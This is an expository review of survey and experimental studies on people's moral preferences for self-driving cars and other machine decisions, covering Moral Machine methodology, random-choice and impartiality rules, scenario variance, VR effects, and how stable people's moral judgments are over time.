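The table shows only that the two studies' results could be compatible, because real visitors don't divide into three types and the two samples differed. The results for age, fitness and gender are nearly compatible. A majority of visitors may have wanted the car to ignore age, and the Moral Machine could not have detected it. Among the personal traits, the worst mismatch is for status, where the Moral Machine found more than twice the largest effect compatible with the second study.

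### What the sliders add

Awad and colleagues relied mainly on evidence from an unpublished part of the Moral Machine. After 13 dilemmas, visitors who agreed to help explain their decisions saw a page with nine sliders. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and visitors who wanted the car to treat both alike could set the slider to the midpoint. No option mentioned killing.

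The results cover 585,531 visitors who moved at least one slider. On four sliders, the answers clearly favoured one side: humans over pets, more lives over fewer, young over old, and lawful over unlawful pedestrians. The most common setting was equal treatment for women and men, fit and unfit people, pedestrians and passengers, and staying on course and swerving. These four comparisons had all shown weak effects in the dilemmas. The only clear reversal was on status, where visitors had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but mostly chose equality on the slider. Awad and colleagues suggest that visitors had shown a bias in the dilemmas that they would not want a car to act on.

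The sliders' starting positions weaken this evidence. Each slider began at a rough estimate of the visitor's preference, based on the dilemmas they had just completed. Someone who had spared the younger group in both age dilemmas would probably have found the age slider already set toward the baby.

A slider's starting position can influence answers. *Where Should I Start?* reports four web experiments with between 490 and 3,744 participants. On 101-point scales, significantly more people chose a value when the slider started there, but scales with 7 or 21 points showed no consistent effect. The Moral Machine's continuous sliders were more like the 101-point scales. In another experiment, described by Stanford's business school, people who used sliders gave answers closer to the starting point than people who clicked buttons, including on moral judgments. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair add that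 visitors to the Moral Machine may not have wanted to contradict decisions they had made a minute earlier.

Awad and colleagues also analysed each slider using only the people who had moved it, and found the same pattern. This excludes people who ignored the slider, but also those who were happy to leave it where it was because it started at the midpoint. About two-thirds of visitors didn't move the least-used slider. People who moved a slider may still have stopped too close to where it started.

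Any effect of the sliders' starting positions would have favoured agreement with the dilemmas. The eight agreements are therefore weaker evidence than that number of visitors would normally provide, including the four where the slider probably started near the middle and stayed there. The reversal on status is stronger evidence because it went against any such effect. If the researchers had started each slider at a random position, they could have measured the effect and corrected for it.

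### Outrage and coin tosses

Other researchers asked about random choice instead of using the vague phrase "treat equally". In *Deliberately Prejudiced Self-Driving Vehicles Elicit the Most Outrage* (2021), De Freitas and Cikara measured how angry people were at different ways of programming a car. Participants were outraged by cars that deliberately killed members of a particular group, such as the old or the young, even when they did not favour that group. Cars that chose their victims at random provoked less outrage. This summary comes from *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025).

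Outrage is a different measure from choice. A parent may want a car to save the child and still be angry at a company that wrote a rule for killing pensioners. Awad and colleagues say they want to predict how the public will react after a real accident, and outrage may be the more relevant measure for that. Bonnefon and colleagues note in their review that outrage also seems to depend on who discriminates, with people less outraged by a machine than by a human who does the same thing.

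*Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas* (Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz, 2021) tested whether people would choose random selection even when it might harm more people. In a German laboratory, students earned an average of €8.70 for a tedious task. Some then had to choose between cancelling one other participant's earnings, cancelling two others' earnings, and letting a computer pick one of these outcomes with equal probability. Among 50 students whose decisions had real consequences, 48 percent took the money from one person and 46 percent let the computer pick. Among 52 who knew that nobody would lose anything, the figures were 55.8 and 34.6 percent.

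Bodenschatz and colleagues conclude that random choice is more attractive when the consequences are real, but their data are too weak to support this. The difference is about 11 points, with a margin of error of about 19 points.

The researchers also considered whether people choose at random merely to avoid responsibility. The students knew in advance that they would find out who had lost the money, so the random draw could not keep them ignorant of the result. In a second study, 72 other students divided 100 points between three deciders according to how moral their choices were. Half gave the most points to the decider who let the computer pick, and 45.8 percent gave the most to the one who took money from a single person. Many people evidently see random choice as a moral position. But the second group only rated other people's choices, so some students in the first study may still have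 chosen at random to avoid responsibility.

The third study used two stories and an American online panel. In the first story, an empty self-driving car must kill either one pedestrian or two. Of 389 participants, 67.6 percent wanted the car to save the two, and 30.6 percent wanted a random draw. In the second, a hospital algorithm must assign the only available specialist to either a 50-year-old with a 75 percent chance of survival or a 59-year-old with an 85 percent chance. Of 372 participants, 51.1 percent chose the random draw. Random choice was more popular when neither outcome was clearly better, although the stories also differed in other ways. About two-thirds of those who did pick a patient saved the older one, so most of them seem to have given more weight to a ten-percentage-point advantage in survival than to a nine-year difference in age.

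### How not to decide, and how to decide

Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman argue that research on equal treatment had conflated impartiality with decision rules. Impartiality, in the sense they take from the philosopher Bernard Gert, means that certain considerations have no influence on a choice. A car that ignores those considerations still needs a decision rule to determine what it does.

Suppose a car is heading towards a woman and can avoid her only by swerving into a man. An impartial car must ignore their sex, but that isn't enough to determine what it should do. If it chooses at random, each person has an even chance of dying. If it follows a rule of inaction, it stays on course and the woman dies because she happened to be in the way. If it alternates, it stays on course in one such accident and swerves in the next. A rule to save the most lives doesn't settle the choice, since one person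 dies either way. All these rules are impartial, but only some are equal in any further sense, because the woman has no chance of surviving under the inaction rule.

Some accidents need more than one rule. In another of their examples, a car is about to hit a mother and her child. It can swerve left and kill only the child, or swerve right and kill only the mother. If it stays on course, it kills both. Under a rule to save the most lives, the car should swerve, but the rule doesn't determine the direction. A random draw among all three outcomes would sometimes kill both people needlessly. Combining the two rules solves the problem, because the car first excludes staying on course and then chooses a direction at random.

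To find out which rule people prefer, the researchers asked 102 people on Prolific about three pairs of potential victims: a man and a woman, a doctor and a homeless person, and a child and an elderly person. Each participant answered nine questions, three for each pair. The first two options were always to run over one person or the other, and the third was inaction, random choice or alternation.

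| Averaged over | Share choosing the impartial rule |
|---|---|
| Man or woman | 89.5% |
| Doctor or homeless person | 73.5% |
| Child or elderly person | 41.2% |
| Inaction offered | 76.1% |
| Random choice offered | 67.0% |
| Alternation offered | 61.1% |

Paulo and colleagues describe inaction as the most attractive rule, but participants never compared the rules directly. More of them gave up a personal preference in favor of inaction than in favor of random choice. That is not quite the same as preferring inaction to random choice, and participants might choose differently if one question listed all three rules.

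*Equal Chances or Fewer Victims?* (Matros, Bilen and Matros, 2026) reached a different conclusion about random choice. Three experiments asked how a car should be programmed when it can save either one life or many, and found support for giving passengers and pedestrians equal chances of survival. That support persisted under different framings and when other probability-based rules were added as options.

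This result conflicts more with the American car study than with Paulo and colleagues. Matros and colleagues asked about groups of unequal size, while Paulo and colleagues always set one person against another, so inaction may appeal to people only when the numbers are equal. But the American study also used unequal numbers, with a car that must kill either one pedestrian or two, and people chose the random draw in less than a third of their answers. Matros and colleagues, however, set passengers against pedestrians, and people may see an even chance as a fair compromise between those two groups. That reason doesn't apply to two groups of bystanders on the pavement.

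### Six measurements of one preference

Age is the trait on which the methods disagree most.

| Question | Spare the young | Treat both alike |
|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine, pairs of accidents | 74.5% of choices | not offered |
| Bigman and Gray, two options | 96.1% | not offered |
| Bigman and Gray, "treat equally" | 22.2% | 77.3% |
| Bigman and Gray, decide "without considering" age | 38.8% | 61.1% |
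| Moral Machine, slider | clear lean to the young | midpoint available, not the most common setting |
| Paulo and colleagues, a specific rule | 58.8% | 41.2% |

Support for sparing the young ranges from 22 to 96 percent, depending on the question. The Moral Machine's dilemmas measured how often visitors spared the young when they could also base their choice on other features of the accident. Bigman and Gray's two-option question measured which group people put first, but not how strongly they preferred it. Their two impartiality options measured support for the same principle, but only the second made the deaths explicit. The slider recorded how far people would adjust a position that the software had inferred from their earlier choices.

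Paulo and colleagues offered a more demanding impartial option, which required participants to accept a particular mechanism that would sometimes kill the child. They suggest that this explains why they found much less impartiality about age than Bigman and Gray had. Their sample was small, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 32 to 51 percent, but even 51 percent is well below 61.1 percent.

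Yet the same change of question had much less effect on answers about gender. As the impartial option became more concrete, support for it fell from 97.9 to 92.6 to 89.5 percent for gender, and from 77.3 to 61.1 to 41.2 percent for age. If people simply disliked specific rules, support should have fallen by similar amounts for both. More likely, many people feel torn about age. They agree that a car should value all lives equally but also want it to save the child, and the wording determines which view guides their answer. Few people seem to want as strongly to save one gender over the other.

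Awad and colleagues raise a similar possibility in their reply. The two methods may measure one stable set of preferences in different ways, or people may hold "fragmented, inconsistent preferences" that have yet to settle. The evidence fits stable preferences about gender and unsettled ones about age.

### Which preferences survive

People prefer to save more lives under nearly every method tested. Saving more lives received 99.6 percent of answers when Bigman and Gray offered two options, and 60.0 and 81.6 percent with the two versions of the impartiality option. It received about two-thirds in the American car study. A German study described in Horasis' *The ethics of autonomous driving* let people choose how close a self-driving car should drive to the vehicles on either side. They kept it in the middle when both vehicles carried the same number of people, and moved it towards the one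 with fewer when the numbers differed. However, the laboratory students with real money at stake were evenly split between sparing the larger group and a random draw, and Matros and colleagues found support for even chances.

The preferences for women, fit people and people of high status do not reflect how people think a car should be programmed. When given the option, large majorities ignored sex and fitness, and the most common slider setting for both was equal treatment. The evidence is clearest for status, where three different methods produced results that contradict the Moral Machine's, including one that its own researchers used with its own visitors.

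Hardly anyone wants a car to favour the old. Only 3.9 percent chose this when they had two options, and 0.5 percent did when they could also choose equal treatment. But whether most people want the car to favour the young or to ignore age depends on the question.

Preferences about legality are almost as uncertain. Equal treatment was the most common answer in Bigman and Gray's first study, but a narrow majority in the second wanted to spare law-abiding people, and the slider responses leaned the same way.

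Staying on course had the smallest effect in the Moral Machine, and visitors who used the slider mostly gave it no weight. But in Paulo and colleagues' study, participants accepted staying on course as a rule in about three-quarters of their answers when the potential victims differed only in a personal trait. People may accept inaction as a way to avoid ranking two lives but consider it a poor reason to let more people die.

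The preference for humans over pets was the largest effect in the game, but it has been tested the least rigorously. Bigman and Gray did not ask about it, so the only evidence beyond the forced choices comes from sliders that probably started on the human side.

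## How much do the answers depend on the scenario?

If a thousand people read the coal mine story and blame the robot more than the repairman for doing nothing, the experimenter has learned how people judge this robot in this mine. But the experimenter will usually draw a conclusion about robots in moral dilemmas generally, after testing only one of thousands of possible stories.

Small changes to a study, such as reminding people that engineers programmed the robot or adding an answer option, can affect people's answers. Researchers have also made larger changes, varying what the robot looks like, how certain the harm is, and whether people read about the situation, watch it, or face it in a virtual-reality headset. Some of these larger changes affected the answers a great deal and others hardly at all.

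### One story is a sample of one

An estimate from a vignette experiment can miss the average effect for a whole class of decisions because the participants differ by chance from other people, or because the story differs from other stories. In simplified form, the variance of the estimate is

$$\text{variance} = \frac{\tau^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Here *m* is the number of scenarios and *n* the number of people. *τ* is the standard deviation of the true effect from one scenario to another, and *σ* depends on how much people's answers vary. The standard error is the square root of the variance. Recruiting more people shrinks only the second term.

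If *τ* is 0.5 and the experimenter uses one scenario, the first term is 0.25, so the standard error is at least 0.5 however many people answer. With 25 scenarios, the first term is 0.25 / 25 = 0.01, so the standard error is at least 0.1. The table gives the standard error for several designs. It uses units of Cohen's d and assumes that half the participants read about a human and half about a machine, so *σ*² is 4.

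| Scenarios | 400 people | 4,000 people | 40,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| 25 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

An experimenter with 400 people and 25 scenarios learns more about the whole class than one with 40,000 people and a single scenario.

A *τ* of 0.5 is realistic for this field. The meta-analysis of 440 responses to AI found a spread of about that size, although some of it came from differences in samples and measures. Bigman and Gray's results are similar. The average gap between human and machine was 1.60 for driving, 1.61 for parole, 1.23 for war and 0.60 for medicine. These four numbers have a standard deviation of 0.47, and chance differences in who took part explain only a little of it. If the four domains were a random sample of morally weighty decisions, the estimated average gap for all such decisions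 would be 1.26, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.5 to 2.0. Aversion to machine decisions therefore looks fairly general across decisions like these, but its size is very uncertain, even with close to 3,000 questionnaires.

The coal mine result is also more uncertain for the same reason. Chen and Xie's robot scored 5.6 points higher than the repairman on whether it should sacrifice the miner, with a confidence interval of about −2 to 13. That interval applies only to their story. If the gap varied among sacrificial dilemmas with a standard deviation of 10 points, the interval for the average gap across such dilemmas would run from about −15 to 27.

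Published standard errors usually leave out the first term of the formula, because researchers can't estimate how much an effect varies between stories when they test only one. Even the full formula understates the uncertainty, because it treats scenarios as random draws from the class researchers want to describe. No list of all moral decisions exists to draw from, and researchers tend to reuse stories that have produced effects before.

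The Moral Machine varied who was in the road across an enormous number of scenarios, so its results do not depend on one particular boy or doctor. But every dilemma was an unavoidable crash with known victims, so the game has close to a single scenario for questions about how cars should treat people in traffic.

### What the robot looks like

Readers of the original coal mine story had to imagine the "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot." Malle and Scheutz added drawings of a mechanical robot, a humanoid robot, a human, and an AI with no body. They concluded that the asymmetry in blame appears only for the mechanical robot, but the evidence is less clear-cut.

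The table shows how much more blame, measured on the study's slider, each agent received for switching the train than for doing nothing. The asymmetry is the difference between the human's figure and the robot's.

| Experiment | People in all versions | Human | Mechanical robot | Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, neutral wording | 633 | 20.1 | −7.4 | 27.5 |
| 2 | 941 | 18.1 | 13.4 | 4.7 |
| 3, text only | 423 | 30.7 | 0 | 30.7 |
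| 3, with a picture | same experiment | 17.7 | −5.1 | 22.8 |

The text-only version did not show a picture of the robot, so readers may not have imagined a mechanical one. The second experiment was the largest, and its asymmetry was small and not statistically significant. Malle and Scheutz call this a failure to replicate and, to their credit, report it in full. They then ran a third experiment, in which the agent drops a heavy cart onto the track to slow the train. They report p = 0.031 for the text-only version, but their test statistic gives about 0.06 on the usual two-sided test. With a picture, p was 0.08.

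The claim about appearance has a further weakness. In the first experiment, the mechanical robot differed significantly from the human and the humanoid robot did not. But the two robots did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.11), so the experiment doesn't establish that people judged them differently. People also blamed the bodiless AI in the same pattern as the human, which is strange if they judge agents more like humans when the agents look more human. Malle and Scheutz say they have no ready explanation.

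Robots that look almost human tend to strike people as creepy, an effect known as the uncanny valley. In 2021, Laakasuo and colleagues in Finland showed participants the faces of several agents. Participants judged the almost-human robots' decisions less moral, whichever decision the robots made.

The 2023 follow-up, *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, showed 624 people a full-body photograph of a man or of one of four real robots. Participants then rated the agent's decision in five dilemmas, including the footbridge and a case of euthanasia, from 1 (very immoral) to 7 (very moral). Averaging over the five dilemmas makes the result less dependent on any one of them.

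When the agent chose to kill, people rated the decision 0.36 points lower for the two creepy robots than for the human (95 percent confidence interval 0.00 to 0.72). When the agent refrained, the creepy robots received the most approval. The researchers had not predicted this reversal, and it differs from the 2021 result, in which creepy robots lost approval for both decisions. The effect came from the second creepiest robot, which looked mechanical, and not from the creepiest, a very lifelike android.

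A second study showed 221 visitors to a public library in Espoo computer-generated faces that blended a human with a robot. Appearance made no significant difference. The researchers conclude that the effect occurs only with photorealistic pictures, not with drawings or symbolic faces.

That may be right, but something else must also have differed between the two studies. In the first, the agent's choice to kill or refrain changed the ratings by roughly 1.6 standard deviations, far more than appearance did. In the second, which used four of the same five dilemmas, the choice made no significant difference. The change from photographs to artificial faces hardly explains this discrepancy. Until someone explains it, the second study is poor evidence about the effect of pictures. It was also too small to rule out an effect of appearance as large as the one in the first study.

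### When nobody knows who will be hit

People could reasonably want a different rule when the harm is uncertain, which it isn't in the Moral Machine. *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019) tested this in two experiments with 1,638 participants. A self-driving car had to either stay in its lane and brake or swerve, and it could hit another road user either way. Some participants were told the probability of each collision, and others were told that it was unknown.

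When people knew the probabilities, their preferences changed considerably as the numbers changed. Their preferences changed much less when the probabilities were unknown, and they tended to treat staying in the lane and braking as a reasonable default, even when this did not minimise the expected loss (the harm of each outcome multiplied by its probability). For example, if staying carried a 50 percent chance of hitting one person and swerving a 40 percent chance, a car that minimised expected loss would swerve.

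In the second experiment, participants judged the car after it had hit someone. The outcome affected their view of staying in the lane less than their view of swerving. That may matter to a carmaker that expects the public to judge its software after an accident. The result also changes how to read the Moral Machine's smallest effect, a weak preference for staying on course. Visitors to the Moral Machine knew what lay in both directions, and staying on course seems to matter more to people when they don't know.

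Most traffic involves no emergency. A car that keeps a little further from a cyclist on its right moves closer to the van on its left, so it shifts a small risk from one person to another. In *Autonomous vehicles and moral judgments under risk*, Krügel and Uhl (2022) ask whether cars should minimize the chance of an accident or balance that chance against how bad the accident would be.

The two aims can conflict. An empty self-driving car might be travelling between a car with five passengers and a car with one, where any collision would kill everyone in the car it hits. In the middle of its lane, it has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting each car. If it moves towards the car with one passenger, the chance of hitting that car rises to two in a million and the chance of hitting the other falls to one in two million.

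| Position | Collisions per million trips | Deaths per million trips |
|---|---|---|
| Middle | 1 + 1 = 2 | 5 + 1 = 6 |
| Closer to the single passenger | 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 | 2.5 + 2 = 4.5 |

Moving over causes more collisions and fewer deaths.

In the German survey mentioned in the last section, 1,807 adults positioned a car between two vehicles in December 2021. The sample matched the population on age, gender and region. Each person saw one of 29 situations and could place the car at any of 99 positions. The researchers preregistered the study and avoided the problem with the Moral Machine's sliders by starting the car at a random position.

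Most people seem to have known that moving the car towards the vehicle with fewer passengers made a collision more likely. When the researchers asked 108 returning participants where a collision was least likely, 99 correctly said the middle. People also gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car with one occupant, but chance could explain that difference (p = 0.088).

In some situations, participants imagined riding in the self-driving car. They still moved it towards the vehicle with fewer people, which raised their own risk of an accident, and they placed it about where neutral observers did. This looks very different from the finding that people want other people's cars to save the greatest number but want their own car to save them. It also looks different from the results of four experiments by Mayer, Bell and Buchner on crashes from the viewpoint of a passenger, a pedestrian or an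 observer. In those experiments, the action people preferred depended strongly on the viewpoint, and they tended to protect themselves even when there were clearly more people on the other side.

The size of the sacrifice probably explains much of the conflict. In the standard dilemma, the passenger dies. In the German survey, the passenger accepted a slight increase in a risk that participants knew was very small, and many people who would refuse to die might well agree to that. People may also accept more risk when they imagine being a passenger than they would in a real car. With about 100 people per situation, the survey would often have missed a difference of less than 0.4 standard deviations between passengers and observers in any single pairing, but the researchers also found no difference when they pooled the situations.

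Krügel and Uhl (2025) have since reported a similar result from a much larger study, *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*. The vast majority of its almost 11,000 participants did not treat minimising the probability of an accident as the only goal.

### Drawings, animations and headsets

Researchers can present the same accident to participants as a paragraph, a drawing, a film or a simulation. If the format changed their answers, studies that used different formats would not be comparable.

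Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles*, compared two ways of presenting traffic situations to 204 university students in the Netherlands. One group of 103 saw black-and-white schematic drawings, and the other 101 students saw colour animations of the same situations. Both groups also read a short description. The students then rated, from 1 to 5, how relevant each of ten considerations was to what the car should do. These included physical harm, the pedestrian's responsibility for the danger, and damage to the car.

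The biggest change from drawings to animations was in situations with little danger to people, where the average relevance of damage to the car fell from 3.8 to 3.1. The relevance of physical harm rose slightly in these situations, from 3.58 to 3.77. In dangerous situations, the relevance of the pedestrian's moral responsibility rose from 3.12 to 3.55. Gros and colleagues conclude that animations make people more utilitarian, by which they mean more concerned with reducing harm.

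Not all the results fit that conclusion. The researchers themselves class moral responsibility under fairness, not harm, and ratings of people's social status also rose. People may simply have taken the animated situations more seriously. Participants judged the supposedly safe animations to be safe half the time, compared with 60 percent for the drawings.

The comparison was also loosely controlled. Gros and colleagues tested the two groups about a year apart and did not randomly assign people to them. The second group included 32 people with master's degrees, against 15 in the first. The animations added movement, colour, depth and scenery together, so the study can't show which of them mattered, as the researchers acknowledge. One test, on whether people found the situations relevant, counted 4,285 judgments from 204 people as if each came from a different person, which makes the result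 look more certain than it is.

In *How does the method change what we measure?*, Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019) separated the factors better. Their participants drove towards two obstacles, for example a child and an elderly man, and chose which to spare. In the first study, 85 people each saw both a realistic three-dimensional road and a plain version with text. The researchers randomly assigned them to wear a headset or use an ordinary screen. In the second study, 93 people wore headsets and had either about four seconds or less than two to decide.

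People made much the same choices in all the conditions. They spared children in about 90 percent of cases, elderly people in about 10 percent, and women in about 60 percent. But participants in the second study valued elderly people more on the realistic road than in the text version. The headset comparison can't separate the effect of the headset from that of time pressure, because people using a headset had a time limit and people using an ordinary screen did not. The two together made little difference, though, so neither seems to matter much unless their effects cancelled out.

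Virtual reality has had far larger effects on the footbridge dilemma. Pucci and Gagliardi (2025), in *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, reviewed 29 papers, 26 of them empirical. In a 2016 study by Francis and colleagues, 20 people read about the footbridge and another 20 stood on a virtual one with a joystick. Of the readers, 20 percent said that pushing the man was acceptable and 10 percent said they would do it. Of the people in virtual reality, 70 percent pushed him. Most later footbridge studies also found that people were more willing to push in virtual reality than in text, but the gap ranged from about 12 to more than 60 percentage points.

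So a headset hardly affects choices about whom a car should hit but can greatly affect choices about pushing a man off a bridge. Sütfeld and colleagues offer a plausible reason. In the footbridge dilemma, following the rule against killing means saving fewer lives, and seeing the five people on the track may draw attention away from the rule. In their traffic dilemmas, somebody gets hit whichever lane the driver picks, so the choice depends mostly on how people value the potential victims, and a more vivid scene has less effect on it.

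Researchers have had trouble confirming that vividness is the cause. In a 2023 study, Maćkiewicz and colleagues made the workers' deaths easier to see and hear, but participants' choices did not shift significantly, according to Pucci and Gagliardi. The team still found a large gap between headset and text, with about half of the participants pushing in virtual reality and 18 percent of readers approving of pushing. In many of these studies, the question also changes with the format, because readers judge an act while people in headsets perform one.

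Under time pressure, a failure to react can look like a moral choice. In a 2020 driving-simulator study by Samuel and colleagues, 32 drivers had two seconds to react in poor visibility. When they could avoid five pedestrians by steering into an empty lane, only 62.5 percent did so. Nobody prefers hitting five people to hitting none, so many of the others must have failed to see the way out or to steer in time. The same failures could help explain why, when the other lane held one pedestrian, only 43 percent hit that person instead of the five, which otherwise looks like a rejection of saving the greater number.

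Virtual reality experiments also differ from real life. Pucci and Gagliardi describe objections by the philosopher Erick Ramirez, who points out that some experiments placed participants in a scene without explaining why they were there. One must have felt more like a video game than a disaster, because participants floated above a rail yard and faced eight dilemmas in rapid succession.

### Are the crashes too unrealistic to matter?

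De Freitas and colleagues, and Cecchini and Dubljević, argue that trolley-type crashes are too unrealistic to guide the design of cars. A car would seldom have exactly two options, both fatal, or be able to identify who was in each path. If it could steer precisely enough to hit one person rather than another, it could often stop or slow down instead. Some engineers and philosophers therefore say that a car in such an emergency should brake as hard as it can in a straight line. According to Gros and colleagues, Cecchini proposes studying moral judgment with realistic traffic simulations.

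A related objection is that dramatic crashes distract from decisions that cars make all the time. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) discusses a patent for a self-driving car that, when it is between a large truck and a small car, shifts within its lane to keep further from the truck. No single trip contains a dilemma, but over millions of miles truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes than people in small cars. Somebody has to decide whether that is fair, and asking people whom a car should kill won't settle it.

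Researchers behind the Moral Machine reply that simple scenarios isolate causes. In a film of a real accident, the child may also be nearer, smaller and harder to see than the adult, so a viewer who wants the car to avoid the child might be responding to any of those differences. In a bare drawing, the experimenter can change the age and keep everything else the same. Sütfeld and colleagues add that such studies can show where people's intuitions conflict with moral theories or regulations, but are not meant to provide a blueprint for how cars should behave.

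The reply is right that a well-designed dilemma can show that a victim's age affects people's choices, however rarely such a crash happens, just as a drug trial can show an effect in patients who are healthier than most. Some of these effects also persist when the scenario is more realistic, as the preference for children did on Sütfeld's simulated road. People who prefer to talk about risk still need to make moral judgments. Goodall notes that standard risk management treats all lives as equivalent and ignores who bears a risk and how. A planner who uses it must still ask whether the people exposed to a risk benefit from it and whether the risk is distributed fairly.

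But isolating a cause doesn't show how much it matters elsewhere. The critics are right that certainty, control and a forced death are features of the scenario, and an experimenter who holds them fixed can't learn how they affect the answers. When researchers did vary them, the answers changed in ways that matter for design and that a carmaker would not have expected from the Moral Machine's results alone. People leaned towards braking when they did not know the odds, and they accepted small risks to themselves.

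More realism would not solve the problem by itself, either. If effects vary as much between accidents as Bigman and Gray's did between domains, an experiment that simulated one accident in perfect detail would still have a standard error of about 0.5.

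## Do people's answers last, and do they match what people do?

People's moral judgments can change when the wording or the story changes, and sometimes they change within a few days even when the question stays the same. Most of the experiments described so far asked each person each question only once, so they can't separate a settled opinion from a passing one. A few researchers have asked the same people the same questions again. Others have compared what people say about imaginary harm with what they do when the consequences are real or seem real.

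### The same two patients, again and again

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, studied kidney allocation, a task for which some researchers want to train AI on people's moral choices. In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of invented patients and chose who should have priority for the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including the years of life a transplant would add, the number of dependent children, past violent crimes and drinking before diagnosis. Six of the pairs came back twice in every session, with the patients and features reordered to make them harder to recognise. Sessions were about two days apart.

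Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three valid sessions, and the results cover only those 404. People who abandon a repetitive survey may also answer it less carefully, so the answers of those who stayed probably changed less between sessions than the full group's would have.

Keswani and colleagues measured response stability as the share of times a person gave their more frequent answer to the same pair of patients. On average, 6 to 20 percent of answers differed from the person's usual one, depending on the pair. Answers were most stable for the two pairs in which seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. They varied more for the other four pairs, in which each patient had the advantage on the same number of features.

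An earlier study by Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, had fewer people but up to ten sessions over two weeks. In its larger experiment, 52 people gave their usual answer more than 99 percent of the time when nearly everyone chose the same patient, and 86 to 88 percent of the time on three controversial pairs. Only five people answered every repeated pair the same way each time. Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes, because people took longer when they departed from their usual answer. For one pair, they took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the usual answer.

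Participants in both studies chose between patients and did not judge a machine. The results therefore apply more directly to the choices developers use to train AI than to judgments about how much blame a robot deserves.

### What 80 percent stability means

Suppose that someone gives their usual answer 80 percent of the time, and that each answer is independent of the last. Two answers agree if both are the usual one or both are the other one:

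$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68$$

Someone who departs from their usual answer 20 percent of the time will give two different answers 32 percent of the time when asked twice. If they depart from it only 6 percent of the time, the two answers will differ about 11 percent of the time.

This also limits how well an AI model can predict the person's answers. It can do no better than predicting the usual answer every time, which will be right 80 percent of the time. A model with 80 percent accuracy may therefore have learned everything it can from the person's choices. A model that matches 95 percent of its training answers has probably memorised some of the noise. The limit would be higher only if the lapses followed a pattern that the model could detect, such as tiredness late in a session.

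The stability score overstates how consistent the least consistent people are, because the researcher identifies each person's "usual" answer only after seeing all their answers. Someone who answered six times by tossing a coin would score about 66 percent on average, rather than 50.

Inconsistent answers affect group results too. If 90 percent of people lean towards sparing the young, and everyone follows their own leaning 80 percent of the time, the share of choices that spare the young is

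$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$$

That is close to the Moral Machine's 74.5 percent, so many of the choices there that spared the old may have come from people who usually spare the young. But if people on both sides are equally inconsistent, their inconsistency moves the result towards an even split and can't reverse a majority.

### Noise or a change of mind?

People might also give a new answer because they thought about the question and changed their minds. Such a change should usually last, and people should often be able to report it. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, looked for both signs. They gave 288 people six dilemmas about whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five, then gave them the same dilemmas again about a week later. On average, 14 percent of the answers moved to the opposite side of the scale, ranging from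 8 to 20 percent across the dilemmas. More than half of the participants reversed at least one judgment.

After another week, 241 of them answered a third time. Those who had switched before were more likely than others to switch again, whereas people who had changed their minds for good reasons should mostly have kept their new view. Only 16 percent of participants said they had changed their mind about a dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it, and these people accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals. The question covered only thinking done outside the study, so it would have missed anyone who reconsidered while answering. Still, most of the reversals look like wavering over hard cases.

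The kidney studies contain some evidence of more systematic change. Keswani and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session, then checked how often each person's models from different sessions made the same predictions. The predictions tended to match less often when the sessions were further apart, although the correlation was weak (−0.12).

Boerstler and colleagues showed that models of a person can differ even when the person's views have not changed. They generated answers from a fixed rule, and models trained on different sessions of these answers agreed only about 89 percent of the time, because 60 answers are too few to determine even a fixed rule. For real people, models of the same person in different sessions agreed about 80 to 83 percent of the time, and models of two different people agreed 73 to 78 percent of the time. By this measure, people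 resemble their earlier selves only a little more than they resemble strangers, though the comparison slightly overstates the resemblance between strangers, whose models had more data. But errors from having too few answers should not grow with the time between sessions, so the weak decline that Keswani and colleagues found probably reflects some real drift.

The researchers also divided participants by how stable their answers and models were. The 147 people in the most stable group came to rely more on the feature that mattered most to them. They may have worked out what they thought, or they may have been tired and taken a shortcut. A developer would want to keep the first kind of change and discard the second, but a record of choices doesn't show which one occurred.

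Models trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 least stable people than for the most stable group. Part of that gap is expected because the researchers had sorted people by their inconsistency. Models trained on one session also became less accurate at predicting the least stable group's later answers, which is a more informative result. This decline was statistically significant in three of four tests, and it was smaller for other participants. The study covered only about two weeks, so it can't show how much people's views change over years.

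### The car people praise and the car they would buy

Even a stable answer may be a poor guide to behaviour. The best-known warning about this for self-driving cars comes from *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016). They ran six online surveys in 2015 with 1,928 Americans from Mechanical Turk.

| Study | People | What participants judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
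| 1 | 182 | Whether sacrificing one passenger is more moral than killing ten pedestrians | 76% said yes |
| 2 | 451 | The same sacrifice to save between 1 and 100 pedestrians | 23% approved for one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number |
| 3 | 259 | How likely they were to buy each car, on a 100-point scale | Median 19 for a car that would sacrifice them and a relative, 50 for a protective car |
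| 4 | 267 | How many of 100 points to give a car that kills its passenger to save ten | Median 50 for morality, 50 for other people's cars, 33 for their own |
| 5 | 376 | Whether the law should require the sacrifice, from 0 to 100 | Average below 50 in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | How likely they were to buy a car, with and without such a law | Median 21 with the law, 59 without it |

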